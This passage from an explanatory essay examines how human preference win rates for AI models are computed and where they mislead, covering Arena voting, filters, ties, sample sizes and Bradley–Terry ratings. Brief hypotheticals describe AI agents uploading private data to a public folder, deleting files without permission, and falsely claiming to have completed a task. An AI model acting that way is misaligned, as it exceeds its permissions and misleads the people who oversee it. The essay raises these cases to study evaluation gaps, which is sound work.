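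Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to pairs that appear often. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the weighted votes into one strength per model. Neither step affects the win rate between two particular models, which uses only the votes comparing those two.

### Names, sides and the question

Arena reveals the models' names after the vote and doesn't count votes cast once the names are visible. If raters knew the names, the win rate would partly measure each company's reputation. Users can try to get around this by asking a model who made it. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that contained words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, and it removes those conversations, which account for under 4% of votes. A frequent user might still recognise a model by its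 style.

Randomising the sides prevents voters who favour one position from giving either model an advantage. Suppose 10% of voters always pick the answer on the left, and A wins 70% of the votes from everyone else. A's win rate is 73% if it always appears on the left and 63% if it always appears on the right. With random sides it is 68%, which is still slightly closer to 50% than A's 70% among the other voters, because the votes for the left side split evenly between the models.

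Arena found that people favoured the response on the left in the comparisons it takes from ordinary chats. It also found that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Randomising which side each response appears on can't remove this second effect, so Arena estimates the size of both effects and accounts for them when it calculates the models' scores.

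Chiang and colleagues deliberately ask voters only which answer is better because, they say, it would be difficult to make so many people apply one set of criteria. One voter may care about accuracy and another about tone, and the win rate combines their votes. A narrower question, such as which answer a person would rely on at work, might produce a different winner from the same outputs.

### Recording the choice

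Arena's main comparison mode had four buttons in 2023 and 2024: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, and both are bad. The last two both mean that neither model won, but only "both are bad" records that the voter found neither answer acceptable.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how people used that button between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed during the period, which gave them about 1.26 million votes. In their model of a vote, a person judges the quality of the two answers, *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, and has a minimum standard *r*. The person rejects both answers if the better one falls short:

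$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and the share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and each pair's share rose. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

Chen and colleagues argue that voters became harder to please. Individual voters grew harsher about the same pair of models, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise also remained when the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. This evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. The data identify voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people in an office. They also omit the prompts' text, so the researchers could control only for the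 features that Arena had recorded.

The effect of "both are bad" votes on a win rate depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose the stronger model wins 65% of decisive votes, there are no ordinary ties, and the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%.

| Treatment of "both are bad" | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Half a win to each side | 62.7% | 61.5% |
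| Counted in the total, with no win for either side | 54.9% | 49.9% |

Dropping these votes gives the most stable comparison but removes the only direct record of whether the answers were good enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet people rejected both answers slightly more often at the end of that period (20.6% of comparisons) than at the start (19.4%).

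### What the filters leave out

When comparisons are filtered, the win rate is an average over only those that pass every check. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, a dataset with unusually clear filters. Users of Arena's coding section describe a website, two anonymous agents build it, and the user tries both versions and votes. The dataset has 6,858 of these comparisons, all from July 2026.

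| Condition for inclusion | Consequence for a win rate |
|---|---|
| The user picked a winner | It covers only decisive choices |
| Both websites built successfully | Failed builds don't count against an agent |
| The two versions differ by at least 5% of their characters | Near-copies, which people may find hard to separate, are absent |
| The user spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes on the sites | Very quick and very long assessments are absent |
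| Both sites use React, a common web framework | It covers one way of building websites |
| The user's country is known and is outside the EU, the UK and four neighbouring countries | Most European preferences are absent |

Counting only the comparisons in which both websites build successfully could reverse a result. Suppose two agents build 100 pairs of websites. Agent A's site fails to build 20 times, and the user prefers B's each time. A wins 45 of the other 80 comparisons. A's win rate is 45% over all 100 comparisons, but 56% if the evaluator excludes the failures.

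Chi and colleagues recognise this effect in one of their own experiments. They trained a model to build better websites, and its win rate was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's. They write that this figure understates the benefit of their training method because it covers only sites that built and displayed properly. Under that method, 88.5% of sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% under an alternative they tested. A language model judged the sites, but the same problem would arise with human judges.

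The limits on time are harder to assess. A vote within a minute may come from someone who hardly looked, in which case removing it improves the data. But it may also come from someone who saw at once that one site was unusable, and removing that vote discards a clear win. The recorded time runs from the agents' last message to the vote, so it may also include time the user spent on something else.

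These filters suit the dataset's purpose of testing how well automated judges predict people's choices, but the filtered data would be a poor basis for claims about which agent is more reliable. The public version also omits 468 comparisons because of Arena's internal policies. It lacks 13% of the comparisons about brand websites but only 2% of those about games, so a win rate from the public file gives games slightly more weight than one from the full dataset.

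Filters can also exclude raters. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. Chiang and colleagues describe an early test that compares a user's votes with previous votes on the same pairs of models. The test should catch someone who clicks at random or always supports one company. A sincere person with unusual tastes could also fail it, and a strict version would make the remaining voters appear to agree more than they do.

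### What a rater can observe

Raters can judge only what they notice, which on Arena is usually a finished answer, picture, video or website. Chi and colleagues point out that one application may look better than another and still be broken. Their users could try the websites, but half of them spent about three minutes or less before voting. They would probably miss a fault that appears only on the third level of a game, or when two customers order at once.

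Agents that act on a user's behalf make the problem worse. Suppose two agents tidy a spreadsheet equally well, but one also uploads a copy to a public folder. A person who compares only the spreadsheets has no reason to prefer the agent that kept the data private, and might choose the other for its neater columns. Voters also can't see later harm, because they vote soon after the answer arrives. Someone given confident but bad advice about a medicine may vote for it days before the consequences appear.

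Arena now measures some of this separately. In June 2026 it began ranking agents by signs such as repeated attempts and expressions of disapproval, and by how well they respond to correction. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. Both use records of what happened during a session, which a vote on the result may not reflect.

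A protocol could show raters more, such as a log of every action. This would again change what the win rate measures, because raters would judge the agent's conduct as well as its result. Judging would also take much longer, and a rater who has to read hundreds of actions may skip most of them.

### What one choice records

Even when raters can see everything relevant, a single choice combines many considerations. HUMAINE gives some idea of how they combine, because its raters compare two models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics before naming an overall winner. The results up to June 2026 include 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models.

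Prolific used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that could account for the five ratings. One factor explained 65% of the variance. Prolific concludes that people mostly record a single overall impression, which then influences the separate ratings (a halo effect).

This is plausible, but the analysis can't distinguish a halo effect from real differences that occur together. A better model may well be more accurate, clearer and more trustworthy than its opponent, and careful raters would then rate it higher on everything. Either way, five ratings from one person are much weaker evidence than five independent ratings.

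Prolific also tried to predict people's choices from their conversations. Its best methods were right about 66% of the time, and adding a rater's previous reasoning raised this by only about one percentage point. The company suggests that the similarity between 65% and 66% is probably not a coincidence. That inference is weak because the 65% is a share of variance, which has a baseline of zero, while random guessing between two models is right half the time. Prolific has not yet asked the same people to judge the same pairs twice, so it doesn't know how much of the remaining 34% is inconsistency and how much is stable preference that its methods missed.

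The separate ratings do show that equal votes can come from different judgements. Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes into three groups.

| Type of vote | Share | How likely the rater is to use the winner again, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep: nearly every rating favours the winner | About 42% | 4.52 |
| Focus: some ratings favour the winner and the rest are ties | About 41% | 4.40 |
| Flip: at least one rating favours the loser | About 17% | 4.27 |

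Each of these votes counts as one win. In about one vote in six, the rater thought the losing model was better in at least one respect. Raters most often chose the model they trusted less in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. That trade-off matters for alignment, but the win rate does not record it. However, the differences in satisfaction are small, so most raters who made a trade-off were still content with their choice.

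First impressions may also play a large part in how people vote. Chi and colleagues trained a model to predict votes on games from recordings of an AI agent playing them. The model agreed with 64.4% of the votes when it had only the opening image, 67.8% when it had the first four images, which cover less than a second, and 69.3% when it had the full recording of about five seconds. Much of what can be predicted about a vote is therefore visible almost immediately. This doesn't prove that people vote on appearances, because a game with a poor opening screen is probably also worse to play.

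Prolific has a commercial interest in research that depends on large numbers of human raters. It doesn't release the conversations behind its analysis, so other researchers can't check how it scored them. The finding that one factor dominates is easier to believe than the more detailed claims, because people's ratings of related qualities are often correlated.

### Why preference data lead to a win rate

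A percentage of wins leaves out much of what lies behind each choice, but Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath prove in *Preference learning made easy* that the alternatives are limited. They start with four ingredients: a distribution of prompts, the model under test, an opponent, and the probability that the preference label favours one response over the other. The evaluator chooses the first three, and the probability depends on where and how the evaluator collects the preferences.

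They then set two conditions for any score that is supposed to come from these ingredients alone.

The first condition, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible response from each side. It requires the score to rise whenever the probability of preferring the model's response rises. Without it, a model could get a high score for a response that nearly everyone dislikes.

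The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(p(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

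Here *y* is the model's response, *y*₀ is the opponent's, and *h* is any strictly increasing function. The reasoning is simplest when the number of possible responses is finite. Every model is then a mixture of single responses, so the second condition makes its score an average over single cases. The first condition determines the score of each single case, up to the choice of *h*.

If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of *h* can produce a different ranking. Suppose 90% of people prefer model A to an opponent on one prompt and 20% do on another, while 54% prefer model B to the same opponent on both prompts. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 55% against 54%. If *h* is the logarithm, A scores −0.86 and B scores −0.62, so B ranks higher, because the logarithm penalises a response that most people reject more than it rewards one that nearly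 everyone likes.

The ordinary win rate is easier to estimate than the logarithmic version because an evaluator needs only one vote per comparison. The logarithmic version needs the share of people who prefer each response, which requires either several raters per pair or a model that estimates the share. Most pairs of responses on Arena have a single voter, so evaluators can rarely calculate this share from the votes alone.

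The second condition is reasonable for a general summary of preferences, but evaluators sometimes have good reasons to reject it. Suppose an agent reveals private data in one conversation out of 1,000. Even if every rater noticed the leak and voted against the agent, its ordinary win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Someone responsible for safety may reasonably want a single leak to disqualify the agent, whatever happens in the other 999 conversations, and no average over typical behaviour can express that standard.

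Filtering can accidentally break the condition. If an agent fails to build 20% of its websites, those failures are part of its normal behaviour. A win rate that excludes them describes a hypothetical agent that always succeeds, rather than the one tested.

The theorem also takes the preferences as given. If raters can't see that an agent uploaded a private file, the probability in the formula won't reflect it. If most people prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one, the model that gives the reassuring answer will have the higher win rate, and the score will meet both conditions. Zhang and Ranganath don't argue that people's choices are wise or well informed.

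The proof also does not require the preferences to come from people. In their experiments, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model for each dataset, replaced the original preference labels with its verdicts, and used it to calculate win rates. A fixed rule that favours the run with fewer steps would satisfy the proof equally well. The theorem is a good reason to summarise a set of comparisons with some form of win rate, but not to trust a person's verdict over a rule's or to treat either as a measure of alignment.

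## How ties, disagreement and sample size affect the percentage

A human preference win rate of 60% can mean that people disagree about every task, or that they agree about every task and prefer A on 60% of them. Suppose 100 people compare A and B on each of 100 tasks. If 60 people vote for A and 40 vote for B on every task, A gets 60% of all votes, but an evaluator who lets the majority decide each task gives A a win rate of 100%. If everyone votes for A on 60 tasks and for B on the other 40, A's win rate is 60% by either method.

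| Votes | Average vote for A | Tasks A wins by majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of the 100 people prefer A on every task | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone prefers A on 60 tasks and B on the other 40 | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, a fixed rule that matches the majority on every task also gives A a 100% win rate. It matches only 60% of the individual votes, but no rule that gives one verdict per task could match more, so the lower figure doesn't indicate an error in the rule.

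The majority percentage also depends on panel size. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring A, a panel of three chooses A on 64.8% of tasks on average, a panel of five on 68.3%, and a panel of 25 on about 85%. Larger panels are better at finding the more popular answer, but the resulting percentage shows less of the disagreement among their members.

### Ties and the sign test

Ties can make a win rate seem to rest on more evidence than it does. Suppose 75 of 100 paired tasks are ties, about the share Diaz found for rules that record only success. If A wins 17 of the other 25 tasks and B wins 8, A's win rate is 54.5% when each tie counts as half a win and 68% when the evaluator drops ties.

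The sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If A and B were equally likely to win each decided task, the 25 results would be like 25 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least 17 heads or at least 17 tails is about 0.11. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this value is below 0.05, so this difference would not count. The test ignores ties, so its result is the same whether the win rate is reported as 54.5% or 68%. A value of 0.11 doesn't show that the agents are equally good, because 25 decided tasks are too few to detect most differences.

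For the 68%, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 49.7% to 86.3%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 46.5% to 85.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and a benchmark of 100 tasks may have only 25 on which the two agents get different results.

A common shortcut treats the 54.5% as a share of 100 coin tosses, which gives an interval from 44.7% to 64.3%. That is about twice as wide as it should be, because half-points vary less than whole wins and losses. Calculating the interval from the actual verdicts gives 49.7% to 59.3%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, criticises the report on the Llama 3 models for using the same shortcut on fractional scores.

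The analysis should also keep the tasks paired. Suppose both agents succeeded on 60 of the tied tasks and failed on the other 15, so that A's success rate is 77% and B's is 68%. The standard error of the 9-point difference is 6.3 points if the evaluator treats the results as two unrelated samples, but 4.9 points if the evaluator calculates it from the difference on each task. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tasks being easy or hard for both agents. Miller calls this reduction in standard error "free".

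The sign test doesn't suit rules that award fractions of a win, such as return-paired preference, so Diaz uses a bootstrap instead. He resamples the tasks with replacement 10,000 times and checks how often chance would produce an average preference as far from zero as the real one. He also corrects for the number of comparisons, because 54 models form 1,431 pairs, and a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 72 of them even if all the models were equal. Under the stricter of his two corrections, which limits the chance of even one false positive, the success rate separates 45.0% of model pairs and lexicographic return separates 66.2%.

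### Repeated runs

If the policies and the environment are both deterministic, rerunning a task from the same starting point adds no independent evidence, because every run produces the same record. Ten runs of each task would turn the 17–8 split into 170–80, and a sign test on those 250 results gives a probability below one in a million, even though the evaluator has still tested only 25 tasks on which the agents differ. Repeats can confirm that the software is reproducible, but testing whether A's lead extends beyond the original tasks requires new ones.

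Repeats are useful when a policy samples its answers. If an evaluator runs *n* tasks *K* times each and averages the results for each task, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Here *x* is a task's long-run average, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a deterministic policy, σ² is zero, so repeats have no effect.

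*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, in paired comparisons of models, randomness in the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. When answers are sampled, evaluators can therefore often reduce the noise a lot by running each task several times, provided they average each task's runs before calculating the standard error.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes this noise but may change what the evaluator measures. Suppose model A gives the right one-word answer with probability 90% on every question, and model B with probability 55%. Under greedy decoding both are always right, so every comparison is a tie and A's win rate is 50%. When both models sample, A's win rate is 67.5%. The 67.5% figure describes what users will experience if they get sampled answers.

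Sampling temperature can have a large effect on scores. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether language models can convert nested expressions into another form and back. One model, Phi-4, scored 35.7% with greedy decoding and 13.9% at temperature 1. Its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on the most deeply nested expressions, but stayed between 53% and 63% on simple ones at every temperature. The paper suggests that moderate temperatures are unlikely to change the ranking of models, but it varied the temperature for only one model.

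Greedy runs can also hide rare behaviour. If an agent has a 95% chance of asking before it deletes a file and a 5% chance of deleting it without asking, a greedy test will show it asking every time. A thousand sampled runs would include about 50 deletions without permission.

Evaluators describe some runs as greedy when the model is actually sampling its answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) identifies 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, so each of their answers is a single random draw. An evaluator who runs such a model once can't tell an occasional error from one it makes every time.

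### Several votes on the same task

Human votes raise a similar problem, because five votes on one task usually carry less information than five votes on different tasks. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of votes per task, and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same task. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. The following table is for 100 tasks with five raters each, and an average of 60% of votes for A.

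| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 357 | ±5.1 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 227 | ±6.4 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 | ±9.6 points |

If 60% of people prefer A on every task, ρ is 0, because knowing one person's vote on a task doesn't help to predict another's. If everyone agrees on each task, ρ is 1 and the last four raters add no information. These margins apply to claims about a wider population of tasks. A margin for these 100 tasks alone needs to account only for the choice of raters.

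Votes from the same person are also correlated. In the Anthropic dataset with about 2,400 conversations per person, a correlation of only 0.01 between one person's votes would give a design effect of about 25, so the 338,704 conversations would be worth about 13,700 independent ones. If the same raters judge every task, the analysis has to account for both kinds of correlation, for example by resampling whole tasks and whole raters.

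Automatically scored tasks can cluster too. Miller reports standard errors for real models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages makes the standard error about three times as large. For a maths test that repeats each of 250 questions in ten languages, the factor is 1.9. The design-effect formula uses one ρ for all groups, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes is only an approximation when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't. Miller's method doesn't assume a single ρ, because it calculates the correlations within each group from the data.

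### How many judgements are enough

In his January 2026 study, Lee uses a standard formula to estimate how many decisive votes an evaluator needs. Let δ be the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level,

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of votes.

| True win rate, without ties | Decisive votes needed |
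|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

The same arithmetic applies to paired outcomes. If A's true share of decided tasks is 68%, the evaluator needs about 81 decided tasks. With ties on 75% of tasks, the evaluator must run about 325 tasks in total, rather than 100.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. Half of the pairs were at least 32 points from an even split, so about 26 votes would have been enough. But six pairs, or 17.6%, were within 10 points of even. The median lead among those six was 7.2 points, which requires about 506 decisive votes. Ties are also more common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1%. At that rate, it would take about 640 votes in total to get 506 decisive ones.

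He found a larger share of close pairs in BigCodeArena, where people compare programs they can run. There, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were within 10 percentage points of an even split. This figure is less reliable than the Arena figure because he included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, and models that differ a lot can easily split ten votes 6–4 by chance.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the size of the lead. In his example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 731 votes, but the pilot's 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study would need 66 votes if the true win rate were 70% and more than 26,000 if it were 51%. A pilot this small can identify a very large lead but is a poor guide to the size of a small one. It is safer to decide in advance what size of lead would matter and plan the study for that.

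He also argues that a curated set of questions makes differences easier to detect than Arena's open-ended prompts, but the evidence is mixed. At equal numbers of votes, he finds stronger signals on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions. But the median lead is smaller there (28.5 points, against 32.1 on Arena), and the share of close pairs is slightly higher. He also reports that results vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. However, nearly every Arena prompt has only one vote per pair of models, so differences between prompts can't be separated from disagreement between people.

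All these numbers are based on the assumption that votes are independent. Lee checked for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost none, as expected when prompts rarely repeat. That check doesn't cover repeated votes by the same person or influences that affect all voters. Lee calculates that with a correlation of 0.001 between all votes, no practical number of votes would reliably detect a true win rate of 55%. Collecting more votes also doesn't correct a judge's systematic errors, which need a separate adjustment.

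### The size of each win

A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so an agent can win most comparisons and still do worse on average. Suppose agent A saves customers $1 more than agent B on each of 99 bookings, then makes a mistake on the hundredth that costs the customer $5,000. A's win rate is 99%, but its customers are worse off by about $49 per booking on average. The sign test also ignores size, so its result would be very strong evidence that A wins more often.

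The sample may also contain no disasters. If an agent makes the $5,000 mistake once in 1,000 bookings, a test of 100 bookings has about a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator who cares about such failures needs to look for them directly and report their number and severity alongside the win rate.

### One strength per system

Evaluators who compare many systems often turn the win rates into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength θ:

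$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The chance of winning depends only on the difference in strengths. The Elo system uses the same curve on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Ratings can also come from paired outcomes, as when Diaz fits the model to the fractions of a win that his rules award.

Assuming one strength per system lets the model predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of each win are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1 that A beats C, or a 69% chance.

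That prediction can be badly wrong if the preferences form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who judges a robot's behaviour by its position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Three policies might compare as follows.

| | Position | Speed | Stability |
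|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. No set of strengths can reproduce these results, because A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% win rate for every pair.

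The columns could also represent three voters, each with a consistent ranking. Two of the three would prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Or the columns could represent three tasks on which a fixed rule ranks the policies by speed, so outcome win rates can form cycles too.

Ratings can conflict with head-to-head results even without a cycle. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the systems A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none, so A wins seven of its ten comparisons while C wins six, and Elo puts A first.

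Lanctot and colleagues propose a method designed to put C first, because C beats every opponent. There is also a case for A, which no voter ranked last, while two of the five ranked C last. The choice depends on whether the evaluator cares more about winning each head-to-head contest or doing well overall. A table of head-to-head win rates beside the ratings would let readers see the conflict.

### When people prefer a mixture

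People may also prefer a mixture of two policies to either policy alone. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two ways of driving a car. Policy A is comfortable but slow, policy B is fast but less comfortable, and 60% of people prefer A to B. Policy R chooses A or B with equal probability.

In the example, a majority prefers R to both A and B. If a mixture's win rate were the average of its parts' win rates, R would win 45% of comparisons with A (the average of 50% and 40%) and 55% with B. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that R is acceptable on both comfort and speed, while A and B each do badly on one.

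This conflicts with Zhang and Ranganath's condition that a mixture's score must be the weighted average of its parts' scores. The condition holds automatically if R picks A or B once per journey and each passenger judges only that journey. It can fail if passengers judge a journey that switches between the two styles, or judge R's behaviour over many journeys. A win rate from single journeys could therefore miss a preference that people would express about the policy as a whole.

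Besides the comfort-and-speed illustration, Bhatia and colleagues ran a study with simulated cars. Fifty people compared five driving policies on overall preference and on qualities such as speed and collision risk. The researchers used these answers to design two random mixtures, which switched between policies during a drive. A second group of 41 people then compared the mixtures with the original five. In that group, 66% preferred one mixture to the most popular single policy, but 71% preferred that policy to the other mixture.

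For the successful mixture, Bhatia and colleagues report a one-sided *p* of 0.0298, which counts only results in the mixture's favour. A two-sided test gives about 0.06, and neither figure is adjusted for their having tried two mixtures. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that a majority can prefer a mixture to its best component, but a larger sample would be needed to establish this.

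## Studies that measured the same behaviour both ways

An evaluator who has both a rule's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same pairs can compare them in three ways. The first is item agreement, the share of pairs that have the same winner under both methods. The second is whether both methods rank the systems in the same order. The third is the difference between a system's win rate under the rule and its win rate under people's judgements.

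Good results on one comparison don't guarantee good results on the others. Suppose people and a fixed rule both judge 100 pairs, with no ties. People choose A on 50 and B on 50, and the rule gives a different result on 20 of the pairs. Item agreement is 80%, but the rule's win rate for A could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

| The 20 disagreements | A's win rate from people | A's win rate from the rule |
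|---|---|---|
| People chose A and the rule chose B on all 20 | 50% | 30% |
| Ten in each direction | 50% | 50% |
| People chose B and the rule chose A on all 20 | 50% | 70% |

The gap between the two win rates cannot exceed the share of pairs on which the verdicts differ. If people had preferred A on more than 70 of the 100 pairs, a rule that disagreed with them on 20 would still have put A ahead. But equal win rates imply little about agreement on individual pairs. Both could be 50% even if people and the rule chose opposite winners on every pair.

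Item agreement also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If people and a rule each favour A on 90% of pairs for unrelated reasons, they will agree on about 82% of pairs. Agreement of 80% would then be slightly below chance, although it is well above the 50% expected by chance in the example above.

### Agreement on single comparisons

Atreya and colleagues collected progress scores and a preference for each of 612 pairs of robot runs. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm. In each session, an evaluator ran two anonymous policies on a task, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice. The evaluator then scored the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs.

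The evaluator's preference conflicted with the scores in 11% of the comparisons, either because the evaluator gave both policies the same score but clearly preferred one, or because the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. The written explanations describe differences that the scores did not capture. In one session, both policies moved a mouse as instructed, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up again. In another, both closed a drawer most of the way, but one turned aside towards some plastic food first. In a third, both put a cup on the table, but then one returned to its starting position while the other kept grabbing at the cup.

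A rule that broke ties by speed, like some of those Diaz tested, would probably have matched the evaluators' preferences on the mouse and the drawer. It would not have penalised the robot that kept grabbing at the cup, because the grabbing came after both robots had put the cup down. Scores and preferences therefore differ partly because of timing, which a log can capture, and partly because of behaviour that whoever wrote the rule may not have anticipated.

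The 11% also limits how far apart the two win rates could be. If every conflict involved equal scores, each would move the win rate by half a comparison, so the gap could be at most 5.5 points. If every conflict were a reversal, the gap could be as large as 11 points. The published figure combines both kinds, so the true limit is between 5.5 and 11 points.

Because the same person gave both the score and the preference, an evaluator who liked a policy may have scored it more generously. A sensor measuring how far the drawer had closed would not have this bias, so a fixed rule might well conflict with people's preferences in more than 11% of cases.

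### Agreement on rankings

Atreya and colleagues also built a reference ranking from each policy's average progress score over all the tasks. Rankings from the paired preferences came close to this reference with about 100 comparisons and improved with more. They were closer to it than the ranking from a conventional evaluation, which ran each policy 44 times on 17 standard tasks. This suggests that the choice of tasks can affect a ranking more than the choice between scores and preferences. However, the comparison favoured the preference rankings, because the same evaluators and tasks had produced the reference.

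*RobotArena ∞* ranked six robot policies once by human preference and once by an automated score, and reports that the two rankings matched exactly. Crowdworkers watched pairs of videos from simulated environments, chose the better run or declared a tie, and explained their choice. The human ranking is based on 8,749 of these comparisons. For the automated ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro received video frames along with the positions of the robot and the objects, and estimated how much of the task the robot had completed. A run's score was the average of these estimates over the last 30% of its frames.

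Six policies can be ranked in 720 orders, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the match is less surprising given that π0 and X-VLA were clearly the strongest. If any reasonable measure would put those two on top, only 48 orders remain. The match also doesn't show how large each lead is. People might prefer the first policy to the second in 55% of comparisons while it gets the higher automated score in 90%, and the two rankings would be the same.

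The automated score in *RobotArena ∞* comes from a model, so the study doesn't compare people with a fixed rule. The study adopted the average over the last 30% of frames after finding that it matched progress scores from people, so some agreement with other human judgements is likely. The human ranking covers only environments built from one dataset, Bridge. The automated scores were very different in environments built from another dataset, RH20T, with RoboVLM highest at about 19% and X-VLA at zero. The match on Bridge is not evidence that people would agree with the RH20T scores.

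The simulator also stores the position of every object, so for a task such as putting a carrot on a plate, a short script could check whether the carrot ended up there. Running such scripts on the videos that the crowdworkers judged would let the study compare outcomes directly with human preferences.

### Working code and preferred games

Rankings from tests and from people matched less well in a study of AI-built video games. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build browser games from scratch to written specifications. The benchmark has 108 tasks in 14 genres, and agents typically took several hours to build a game.

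The study evaluated the games in three ways. Functional tests checked the rules in each game's code, such as whether an attack does the specified damage. An AI agent recorded key moments from each game, and a model judged the recordings for visual presentation and playability. People played two games that different agents had built for the same task and voted for the better one without knowing which agent had built each. The preference score below is a Bradley–Terry estimate of an agent's win rate against an average opponent, with ties and "both bad" votes counted as half a win for each side.

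| Agent's model | Functional tests | Presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

The functional tests and the players' preferences give the same order for three of the six pairs that the four agents form, which is no better than a random order would do on average. But two of the three reversals are close to ties. Sol and Astra differ by only 0.1 points in preference, and Astra and Kimi K3 by only 0.4 points in the tests. The clearest reversal is between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 is 8.6 points ahead in the tests and 9.9 points behind in preference. The preference gap is only 3.2 points in the plain win rates, which don't adjust for the strength of each agent's opponents.

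Astra and Kimi K3 have almost equal functional scores, but their preference scores imply that players would choose Astra's game over Kimi K3's about 82% of the time.

Presentation and playability each agree with the players on five of the six pairs, and both disagree on Kimi K3 against GLM-5.3. Bai and colleagues suggest that the recordings were too limited, because the judge saw short silent clips while people played whole sessions. Software also set up the game's state in 63% of the recorded moments, so a game could look good at a moment that ordinary players would struggle to reach.

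The functional tests come close to applying a fixed rule. Before looking at any game, an AI agent split the requirements into small items that every game for that task had to meet. Other agents then wrote tests to fit each game's code, because no two games had the same structure. The tests could then run without further judgement, although a badly written test could still fail a working game.

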